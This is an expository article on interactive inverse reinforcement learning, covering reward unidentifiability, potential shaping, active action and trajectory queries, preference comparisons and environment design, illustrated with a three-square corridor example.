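# Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: inferring an expert's unknown objective by asking, testing and acting together

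## What does watching an expert leave undetermined?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first treated it formally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving to show why the approach is useful. Hardly anyone could write down exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but plenty of people can drive, so one might extract such weights from driving data instead.

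The learner is the system that infers the objective, and the expert is the person or agent it watches. In the original problem, the learner only watches. Interactive versions let it ask the expert questions, choose the situations the expert faces, take corrections, or act beside the expert. How much these abilities help depends on what the learner can't determine by watching alone. Watching leaves a lot about the objective undetermined, even when the learner sees everything the expert would do and the expert never makes a mistake.

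### Three squares in a row

The standard model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. An MDP without its reward function is called an environment.

A grid world with three squares in a row, w, y and x, is enough to show the parts. An agent can step left, step right or stay, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it was. After each action, it collects R(s), where s is the square it is now on. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step later is worth half as much.

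A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The expert's policy here is to step right from w, step right from y and stay on x. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent gets if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the reward is 1 on x and 0 on the other squares. Staying on x forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. On y, stepping right is also worth 2, staying put is worth 1, and stepping left is worth ½.

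The learner knows the environment and the policy, and wants R. Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

R is the list of rewards, one per state. Each row of the table $P_a$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state after action a, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for the actions the policy picks. I is the identity matrix. The inverse $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so multiplying it by R gives the total discounted reward for starting in each state and following the policy. Multiplying the result by $P_a$ gives the value of taking a once and then returning to the policy. The inequality must hold in every row, so the agent could not gain in any state by deviating for one step.

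For the three squares, the condition reduces to two inequalities, R(x) ≥ R(y) and R(w) ≤ ½(R(y) + R(x)). Any reward that satisfies both could be the expert's.

The rewards that satisfy every condition make up the feasible reward set. Since each condition is linear in R, the set is convex, so any weighted average of two feasible rewards is also feasible. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because each condition then reduces to 0 ≥ 0 whatever the policy. Zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Normalising the rewards only partly solves this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires them to be non-negative and to sum to one, which makes the set a bounded polytope and excludes the zero reward. But a reward that is the same everywhere remains feasible, and it explains every policy equally well.

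### The agent that walks to x

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a larger grid full of walls, in which an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The same policy fits two explanations. Either only x gives a reward, or another square y also gives a smaller one, and the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it.

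In the three-square corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0, −0.5, 1), listed for w, y and x, all fit what the expert does. The expert may be indifferent to y, like it nearly as much as x, or dislike it but cross it to reach x. With a wall between y and x, an expert that likes y would walk there from w and stay, while one that dislikes y would never leave w.

Amin and Singh similarly rebuild their maze. One version shows that y is rewarding at all. In another, the agent heads for y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. With the discount factor of 0.8 from their simulations, seven extra steps shrink a reward to about a fifth of its value (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), so y must be worth at least about a fifth as much as x.

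A learner that can observe only one environment has to choose from the feasible set by a subjective rule. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, while penalizing large rewards so that most end up at zero. This rule is sensible and easy to compute, but in the corridor, with a moderate penalty, it selects (0, 0, 1) however the expert values y. Amin and Singh tested it in 10-by-10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They tried many mazes and many penalties, observing the agent in one maze at a time, and even the best result misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

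### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Not all of this matters. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) behaves exactly like one with rewards (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1): subtract 1 from each and divide by 3. The constant is background income that the agent gets whatever it does, and the scale is a choice of units. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and advise ignoring it. They also prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state, nothing else is harmless. If two rewards still differ after both have been shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, some environment exists in which they lead to different behaviour. (Adding a constant is safe only because the process never ends. Where an agent can end an episode early, a bonus for every step is a reason to linger.)

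Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity that observing the expert in a different environment could resolve, such as the ambiguity about the worth of y. Amin and Singh give an algorithm that removes it when the learner can choose the environments. But no number of experiments can rule out the all-zero reward, because an agent with no preferences could have behaved in any way. They therefore require the learner to be right only about experts that have preferences.

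### Potential shaping

Rewards can also look very different yet lead to the same optimal behaviour. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the corridor, suppose x still gives a reward of 1, with Φ(y) = 2 and Φ(w) = Φ(x) = 0.

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Action value | Action value after shaping |
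|---|---|---|---|---|
| w to y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay on w | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| stay on y | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| y to w | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| stay on x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x to y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the shaped column would conclude that the agent is rewarded for reaching y and penalized for leaving it, and that the final step to x is a loss. But the best action in each square and the gaps in value between actions are unchanged. On y, for example, all three values have dropped by 2. The added terms cancel along any path because each step takes away what the previous step added for the state it reached, so over an endless path only −Φ of the starting state remains. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, the policy has no influence on the starting state, so shaping cannot change which policy is best, whatever the dynamics.

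Single moves can still carry a positive bonus, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at any point. Going from w to y and back earns a shaped reward of 1 and then −2 at half weight, so the loop gains nothing in total. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) also proved a converse result that, without further assumptions about the MDP, potential shaping is the only change to the reward, apart from a change of scale, guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour.

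Whether shaping is harmless depends on how the learner represents the reward. If the reward is assigned to the whole move, from s to s′, the shaping terms cancel in every environment. If it is assigned to the state and action, it includes the next state's potential under the old dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the shaped reward can then stop being equivalent to the original when the dynamics change.

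The corridor shows how badly this can go. Suppose the learner has stored the shaped rewards by square and action, so that "right from w" gives a reward of 1 and "left from w" gives 0. Then a wall goes up between w and y, and a one-way passage opens from the left side of w to x. The best action from w is now left, with a true value of 2. But using its stored rewards, the learner calculates a value of only 1 for going left, and a value of 2 for pushing right against the wall and collecting 1 every step. It therefore pushes against the wall forever and receives no true reward.

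Recording the whole move does not solve the problem by itself, because demonstrations carry no information about moves the expert could not make. The expert could not jump from w to x in the old corridor, so its demonstrations there cannot show what that jump is worth. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove this formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When rewards may depend on the next state, data from one environment leave the expected reward of a state and action essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by assumption. If the true reward depends on the state alone, the learner considers only such rewards, and the dynamics meet a further condition, then what it learns carries over to any dynamics. Real preferences may not depend on the state alone.

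### Experts that make mistakes

Unlike an imperfect expert, a perfect one never reveals how much worse the actions it avoids are. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes every feasible reward as the sum of a shaping term and a penalty for each action the expert never takes. The penalties can be any size, so if the expert always steps right from state y, the learner finds out that stepping left is no better, but not how much worse it is.

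The usual model of an imperfect expert is Boltzmann-rational: it chooses better actions exponentially more often. The model entered the field with Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Write A(s, a) for the advantage of an action, its value minus the value of the best action in that state. The expert then picks action a with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta A(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta A(s,a')}}.$$

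β is the inverse temperature. When β is zero the expert chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal. With the original rewards and β = 2, the expert on y steps right about 84 per cent of the time, stays 11 per cent and steps left 4 per cent. A learner that knows β can calculate the differences between the action values from those frequencies. The maximum causal entropy expert is similar, but it also takes its own future randomness into account when it values an action. Most of the recent theory uses that version.

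Mistakes therefore remove the freedom in the penalties, and they also fix the scale if β is known. They can't rule out shaping, because shaping leaves every gap unchanged. Skalse and colleagues proved that both kinds of noisy policy determine the reward up to shaping and changes that preserve the expected reward of each state and action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar on models of consumers' and firms' choices over time.

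Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how sensitive the expert's policy is to a small change of the reward in any direction. The sensitivity is zero in directions that correspond to shaping or to states the expert cannot reach, so no number of demonstrations under the same dynamics can provide an estimate of the reward in those directions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit from finite grids to continuous states and actions.

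### What else the learner may not know

So far the learner has known everything about the expert except its reward. In practice, it may also not know how reliably the expert acts on that reward, or whether the expert is performing the task, teaching, or trying to mislead.

Suppose the expert walks from w to y, steps back to w, and then goes on to x. Perhaps it has no preferences and was wandering. Perhaps it slipped, which at β = 2 happens on one in twenty-five visits to y. It might be showing the learner that the passage is open in both directions, or it might have noticed the learner and be hiding how much it wants x. Each explanation fits the same path but supports a different inference about R.

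A single number also can't fully describe an expert's reliability. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people seem to discount the future hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, and that they are often sensitive to risk in ways the standard models leave out. They think it will never be realistic to have a model of human behaviour without such errors, so it is important to know how much error an inference can tolerate. Even in the simple model, observation alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities in the formula above. Whether asking questions can separate them is itself a hard problem.

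The expert also may not be the principal, the person the learner is meant to serve. Villin and colleagues motivate their method with a robotics laboratory in which every demonstration requires a skilled human operator. An operator may care about finishing the shift, sparing a sore wrist or not breaking an expensive gripper. A method that recovers the operator's reward perfectly also recovers these concerns, which the laboratory or its customers may not share. The theorems above don't solve this problem, because they concern the reward that generated the behaviour.

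How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a wrong reward is acceptable if it produces the right behaviour, from trying to understand what someone wants, where the reward itself must be right.

### Three meanings of convergence

Results in this field are often proofs that a procedure converges, which can mean at least three things. The algorithm's estimate may stop changing. The algorithm's regret, the reward lost by following the learner's policies instead of the best available ones, may fall. Or the algorithm may find the true reward, up to differences that never affect behaviour.

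*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) is the classic case of the first two without the third. Its algorithm stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

An algorithm settling on one reward is even weaker evidence that it has found the expert's objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that adding a shaping term to the reward leaves the fit to the data exactly unchanged, so many rewards maximise the fit equally well. The algorithm's answer is stable, but it is unique only because a normalisation selects one of these rewards.

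Regret can also vanish while the reward estimate never converges. In the corridor, a learner whose estimate keeps switching between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) walks to x every time and incurs no regret. Conversely, a learner may identify the reward exactly after a long run of high-regret mistakes, and a theorem about identification does not bound that regret.

Low regret in one environment also doesn't guarantee low regret in another. Villin and colleagues treat transfer as a separate goal, which they assess by taking the policies that are optimal under the learned reward in each of a set of environments and measuring the worst shortfall. By that measure, the learner that pushes against the wall fails, no matter how faithfully it copied the expert in the original corridor.

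## What can queries settle when the environment never changes?

A learner that only watches sees what the expert does only in the states the expert happens to visit. In the three-square corridor, a perfect expert that always starts on x just stays there, so the learner sees nothing else. The simplest remedy is an action query, in which the learner picks a state and asks what the expert would do there. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced this idea to the field. Its learner knows the dynamics, assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, and keeps a probability for each reward the expert might have. After every answer, it updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule.

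### One question on the middle square

Suppose the learner knows that x is worth 1, w is worth 0, and β = 2. It thinks y is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9, and asks what the expert would do on y.

| Answer on y | Probability if y is worth 0 | Probability if y is worth 0.9 | Belief in 0.9 after this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| step right | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| stay | 11% | 42% | 79% |
| step left | 4% | 6% | 60% |

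The two rewards started out equally likely, so the new belief in 0.9 is the probability of the answer under 0.9 divided by the sum of its probabilities under both rewards. For "stay", that is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.11), or 79 per cent. A second "stay" would raise it to 93 per cent.

A perfect expert would step right in either case. Its answer would leave the learner at 50 per cent, however often the learner asked.

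A third candidate is the shaped reward from the previous section, which pays a bonus for reaching y. Shaping leaves the gaps between action values unchanged, so this candidate predicts 84, 11 and 4 per cent, as (0, 0, 1) does. No answer on any square can change the odds between these two candidates, even if the expert is noisy.

### The most that answers can reveal

Questions about what the expert would do can't distinguish between two rewards that produce the same policy. The policy determines the probability of each answer in a state, so both rewards give every answer the same probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies the learner's beliefs in the two rewards by the same factor, and their ratio stays at its prior value. Asking for a whole trajectory doesn't help, because its probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities, and the transition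 probabilities are the same under every reward. Choosing the next question more cleverly doesn't help either, since the argument applies to each question separately.

A learner with unlimited answers in every state would therefore learn only the expert's exact policy in that environment, and nothing more about the reward. If the expert is perfect, every reward in the feasible set would remain possible. With a noisy expert and a known β, the learner still could not distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping.

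In 2009, Lopes and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about the reward. The first kind remains "even with perfect knowledge of the policy", and the second comes from states where the learner doesn't yet know the policy well. Queries remove only the second kind, but they can remove it much faster than watching the expert, and they cover states the expert would never visit by itself.

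### Getting there with fewer questions

Lopes and colleagues' learner predicts how often the expert would take each action under each candidate reward, and asks in the state where those predictions are most spread out. This rule ignores whether the state matters. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), instead chose the question with the largest expected gain in reward from the learner's current position. They compared the two rules on a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.2, where only nearby rewards count for much, the spread rule did about as well as asking at random, and the expected-gain rule did clearly better. At 0.99 the spread rule was ahead by the fourth and fifth questions, so picking the best single question each time doesn't always produce the best series of questions.

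Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on the number of questions. Their method narrows down a set of candidate rewards, as in the game of Twenty Questions. Each candidate implies a best action in each state. For each state, the learner adds up the probability of the candidates that favor each action, then asks about the state where the highest total is lowest.

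Suppose the expert wants to reach w, y or x, and the learner gives each goal a probability of one third. At w, stepping right is best for two of the three goals, and at x, stepping left is best for two. At y, each goal requires a different action, so the learner asks the expert what to do there. If it assumes that the expert gives the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and each wrong one 5 per cent, the answer "right" raises the probability it gives x from 33 to 90 per cent.

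With N candidates, the learner has the correct one with probability at least 1 − δ after

$$t \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

questions, where λ is larger when the expert errs less and when the questions split the candidates more evenly. Doubling the list adds only a fixed number of questions. The proof requires that each candidate has a single best action in every state and that the learner overestimates the expert's error rate. It also needs a way to link any two states by a chain of small steps, each of which changes what only one candidate recommends.

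Melo and Lopes ran simulations with 500 candidates, including the true one. In a driving task with 16,875 states, the learner needed around 10 answers, which is close to the roughly nine steps it takes to halve 500 candidates down to one. A maze with 900 states took around 20 answers, perhaps because its only reward was at the goal and many candidates led to similar behaviour.

N counts distinct policies rather than rewards. If two rewards lead to the same policy, Melo and Lopes drop one and add its probability to the other's, so (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) would be a single candidate. The reduction in queries also depends on restricting the list of candidates. If the expert could have any policy, an answer in one state would give no information about the others, and the learner would have to ask in every state.

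### When the learner doesn't know the dynamics

So far, the learner could ask about any state and knew where each action would lead. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't know where its actions lead, and it has to reach a place before it can ask about it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes four paths that lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. An expert may prefer the treasure to the carrot but still recommend another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that didn't know how hard it is to reach would underestimate how much the expert likes treasure.

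The paper's algorithm, AceIRL, works in rounds. The learner counts where each action has led and what the expert recommended, and calculates how wrong its reward estimate could be for each state, action and time step. This margin of error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. A greedy version of the algorithm then treats the margins as rewards and plans a route through the places where they are largest.

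The greedy version wastes effort on places that are irrelevant to good behaviour, and it doesn't account for how much it will learn during the round. The full version considers only policies that could still be optimal, and picks the exploration route expected to leave the least uncertainty about them.

Up to logarithmic factors, AceIRL needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2 SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

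samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode, R_max the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and ε the error the learner will tolerate. Doubling the episode length multiplies this by 32. A second bound can be tighter, particularly when the expert's best actions are much better than the alternatives.

The first bound is the same as for a learner that samples uniformly and can jump to any state, so having to walk does not worsen the worst-case bound. In simulation, however, walking took more samples. On the four paths, the jumping learner reached the target regret after about 1,900 samples. With 50 episodes per round, AceIRL needed about 10,800, random exploration 17,800 and the greedy version 24,200. In a small grid world, AceIRL did no better than random exploration.

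The guarantee is that, with high probability, every reward in the true feasible set has a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly as good a policy, and vice versa. The all-zero reward belongs to both sets no matter how long the learner explores.

### Whole trajectories from an expert that errs

The feasible set presupposes an expert that never makes a mistake. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gave the first guarantee for active learning from a Boltzmann-rational expert. The learner picks a starting state, and the expert produces a whole trajectory from it. In driving, for example, a person would more naturally drive for a while in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots. The learner knows the dynamics and β, and there are finitely many states and actions.

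To choose the starting state, the learner calculates the expected information gain, which is how much it expects the trajectory to reduce its uncertainty. For uncertainty about the reward r, the gain from a trajectory τ is

$$I(\tau; r) = H(\tau) - \mathbb{E}_r\left[H(\tau \mid r)\right].$$

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term measures how unpredictable the trajectory is to the learner now. The second measures how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the learner knew the reward. Some unpredictability would remain because the expert acts partly at random.

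Leaving out the second term can make the learner repeat a useless query forever. The only earlier method for trajectory queries, by Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023), has the learner ask about the states where the expert's actions are least predictable. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid world with a "jail", a state that no action can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert picks at random, which makes its choice as unpredictable as possible. The learner therefore asks about the jail but learns nothing from the answer. Because its beliefs haven't changed, it asks about the jail again.

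Adding a jail to the corridor shows the difference. The expert's three actions are equally likely in jail, so its next action there has an entropy of 1.58 bits, compared with 1.11 bits on y for the learner that is unsure whether y is worth 0 or 0.9. Kweon and colleagues' criterion therefore favours the jail. But knowing the reward would leave the entropy in jail at 1.58 bits and reduce the entropy on y to 1.01 bits, so one answer gives no information about the reward in jail and 0.1 bits on y.

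Bajgar and colleagues use expected information gain (EIG) in two ways. Reward-EIG measures the information expected about the reward itself. PAC-EIG measures the information expected about whether the learner's current policy leads to bad choices, so it may give no weight to exactly how bad lava is once the learner knows to avoid it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, by the learner's own beliefs, its policy has regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

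For each state and each alternative action, PAC-EIG distinguishes three cases: the learner's own choice is at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least (1 − γ)ε. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because a loss of (1 − γ)ε at every step adds up to ε after discounting. The learner then requests the trajectory expected to give the most information about which cases hold.

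The proof that this process ends starts from a learner whose policy isn't yet good enough. In some state, there must then be a probability of at least δ/|S| that its action loses (1 − γ)ε or more. The learner always takes the action it thinks most likely to be optimal, so there is also a probability of at least 1/|A| that the action is right. A Boltzmann-rational expert would behave differently in those two cases, so an answer in that state carries at least a certain minimum of information. The learner began with a finite amount of uncertainty and can't keep removing that minimum forever. The expected number of queries is at most

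$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}.$$

This bound is extremely loose. For the three-square corridor with β = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives about 19 million queries. In a random 10-by-10 grid, a variant of the method met the same ε and δ within 50 single-action answers. The formula is useful mainly for proving that the number of queries needed is finite and for showing that it grows without limit as the expert's choices approach random.

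The guarantee covers only regret in this environment, so a learner can meet it without identifying the expert's reward. A learner choosing between (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and the shaped reward would meet it before asking anything, because all three lead to the same policy. The guarantee also depends on the learner's prior, and if that prior excludes the expert's true reward, the learner can be confident and wrong.

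Bajgar and colleagues ran each of their experiments on 16 random instances. In the grid with the jail, the learner had to find out how bad three kinds of obstacle were. Both new methods found an optimal policy within 10 trajectories every time, while Kweon and colleagues' method never left the jail.

The other results were closer. The strongest competitor was ActiveVaR, a 2018 method by Brown, Cui and Niekum, which queries the state where a pessimistic estimate of the learner's regret is highest. That estimate can include regret from mistakes made in later states. Suppose the learner must guess between +2 and −2 and then, in the next state, between +10 and −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the pessimistic regret is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. Learning the right choice there leaves an average regret of 9.5 across the two starting points,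 whereas learning the right choice in the second state would leave 1.

Despite this flaw, ActiveVaR roughly matched both new methods in an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere. In the 10-by-10 grid with only two starting states, plain PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR. The variant that weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it did clearly better and reached the target within 50 answers, so the weighting made the difference.

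### Asking which trajectory is better

To learn more than the policy, the learner has to ask about something other than the expert's actions. In a comparison query it shows a person two stretches of behaviour, ζ₁ and ζ₂, and asks which is better. The usual model of the answer is again Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}},$$

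where G is the discounted reward collected within the stretch.

Suppose the person chooses between the single step from w to y and an empty stretch, which earns 0. If y is worth nothing, they pick the step half the time. At β = 2, they pick it 86 per cent of the time if y is worth 0.9, and 88 per cent of the time under the shaped reward. Repeating this question would separate (0, 0, 1) from its shaped version, which no number of action queries could do. This works because a stretch that stops early still contains the potential of its last state, whereas shaping cancels along an endless path.

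Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward completely, except on moves that the dynamics never produce. But the person must count only the reward inside each stretch. Someone who can see that y is next to x may favour the step because of where it leads, and the learner would then mistake a good position for a reward.

The result also requires the person to make mistakes in a particular way. Someone who never errs always prefers a step to x over a step to y, whether y is worth 0.1 or 0.9. A noisy judge with β = 2 picks x 86 per cent of the time in the first case and 55 per cent in the second, so you can infer the size of the gap from the frequency of mistakes. Without mistakes, comparisons may give only the order of the values. That isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because the choice between y for certain and an even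 chance of w or x depends on where y's value falls between the other two.

The table lists what unlimited data from one environment would still leave undetermined, according to Skalse and colleagues' theorems. "Redistribution" means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. An expert choosing actions cares only about the average, but a person comparing trajectories judges the outcome that occurred.

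| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All of a perfect expert's optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A perfect expert's trajectories | The same, and most of the reward in states it never visits |
| A noisy expert's policy, β known | Shaping and redistribution |
| A noisy expert's trajectories, β known | The same, and rewards for moves it can never reach |
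| Noisy comparisons of any stretches | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from starting states | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Error-free comparisons of any stretches | Scale and rewards for impossible moves; in some environments, more |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories from starting states | At least scale, shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable moves |

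The learner can also combine demonstrations with comparisons, as Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did for Atari games in 2018. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each determines something that the other doesn't. For instance, error-free comparisons of complete trajectories don't determine the reward's scale, but a noisy expert's demonstrations do if the learner knows β. Neither source reveals shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, so the combination doesn't either.

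If the comparisons are noisy in the way the model assumes, demonstrations add nothing once there are unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, because these leave strictly less ambiguity about the objective. The reasons to combine the two are then practical. One comparison provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration of 20 moves with four possible actions at each move can provide up to 40 bits. Comparisons are useful where people find it hard to demonstrate the task well.

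Melo and Lopes found that the usefulness of asking for the reward directly depends heavily on the task. In a 19-by-10 grid where only the goal carried a reward, most answers were zero and did little to separate the candidates. They concluded that examples of the right action are generally more informative unless the reward itself is very revealing.

Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy if the learner stays in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons. Because most sources leave similar ambiguities about the objective within one environment, the researchers suggest collecting data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity further.

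## Can the learner identify the reward by choosing the environment?

In the three-square corridor, a perfect expert steps right from y whether y is worth 0 or 0.9, so questions about its actions cannot distinguish those two rewards, but changing the corridor can. Suppose an expert on y must now either stay there forever or gamble, with an even chance of ending up on w or on x forever. If w is worth 0 and x is worth 1, the gamble is worth ½ per step on average, so the expert stays if it values y at 0.9 and gambles if it values y at 0.

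Amin and Singh built a theory on experiments like this one. In each experiment, the learner sets the dynamics and then sees what a perfect expert would do in every state. The states and the reward stay the same across experiments, and the reward depends only on the state the expert moves to. Shifting or rescaling such a reward never changes behaviour, so they compare rewards in a canonical form, where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1. The learner must estimate every state's canonical value to within ε, for any expert that prefers some states to others.

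### Pairs, then gambles

Amin and Singh start with a learner that can choose any dynamics. Their algorithm needs only two actions. If the expert has more, the learner makes each extra action a copy of one of the first two.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The learner groups the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the expert in its current state and the other moves it to the partner state. If the expert stays, it likes its current state at least as much as the partner. This holds for any discount factor, because each option yields a constant reward. A single experiment tests all the pairs, so it halves the candidates for best state, as in a knockout tournament. With d states, the learner needs about log₂ d experiments to find the best one, and a second tournament finds the worst.

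The second stage places every other state on the scale between the worst and best states. The learner makes it impossible to leave either of those two. In any other state s, the expert can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The gamble is worth p per step and staying is worth R(s), so the expert gambles when p is higher than R(s) and stays when it is lower. The learner runs a binary search starting at p = ½, and each choice the expert makes halves the range of possible values for R(s). Each state can have its own p, so one experiment halves the range for all of them.

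Gambles also show why shifting and rescaling are the only changes to a state-only reward that leave the expert's choices the same in every environment. If two canonical rewards have the same best and worst states but assign 0.3 and 0.6 to some other state, a gamble with p = 0.45 distinguishes them. Amin and Singh show that a direct choice between two states is enough when the rewards have different best or worst states.

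The proof doesn't extend to rewards that depend on the whole move from one state to the next, because no experiment of this kind could detect potential shaping.

### Nine experiments for four states

Suppose states A, B, C and D have rewards (1, 2, 3, 4). The learner has to find their canonical form, (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1).

The first experiment pairs A with B and C with D. The expert moves from A to B and from C to D, so only B and D can be best and only A and C can be worst. The second experiment pairs B with D and A with C, and shows that D is best and A is worst. The learner then offers gambles between A and D to an expert at B and to an expert at C.

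| Experiment | p on B | Choice on B | Range for B | p on C | Choice on C | Range for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | stay | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.3125 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.6875 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 7 | 0.3438 | gamble | 0.3125 to 0.3438 | 0.6563 | stay | 0.6563 to 0.6875 |
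| 8 | 0.3281 | stay | 0.3281 to 0.3438 | 0.6719 | gamble | 0.6563 to 0.6719 |
| 9 | 0.3359 | gamble | 0.3281 to 0.3359 | 0.6641 | stay | 0.6641 to 0.6719 |

After seven halvings, each range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.0078, so any number in it is within 0.01 of the true value. The midpoints, 0.332 and 0.668, are off by only about 0.001. (A learner that always reports the midpoint can guarantee an error below 0.01 after six halvings.)

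In general, the two tournaments and the binary search take about

$$2\log_2 d + \log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

experiments. This is at most 2 log₂(d/ε), which is why Amin and Singh give the total as O(log(d/ε)). For a million states and an accuracy of 0.01, it comes to 47 environments. Running the tournaments side by side, as in the example, would save 20 of them.

The total is this small because it counts environments, and in each one the learner sees the expert's choice in all one million states. If the learner could only watch the expert move around, each demonstration would reveal far less. In the second stage, for example, an expert that starts on B either stays there or moves permanently to A or D, so the learner never sees what the expert would do on C. The learner would need a separate demonstration for every state and every halving, or about seven million in all.

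### Choosing from a fixed set

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to set the dynamics arbitrarily. Their second algorithm therefore chooses from a fixed set of environments, which may not contain the gambles the first one requires.

Suppose the learner in the corridor can only add or remove walls between the squares, and that w is worth 0 and x is worth 1. Whether y is worth 0.1 or 0.9, the expert goes to x when it can, and prefers y to w when it can't. The learner could therefore try every arrangement of walls and still not know which value of y is right.

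Some environments are also more useful than others for identifying the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments. A reward learned from evidence in the first works in both, but evidence from the second alone leaves the reward ambiguous, which can cause failures in the first.

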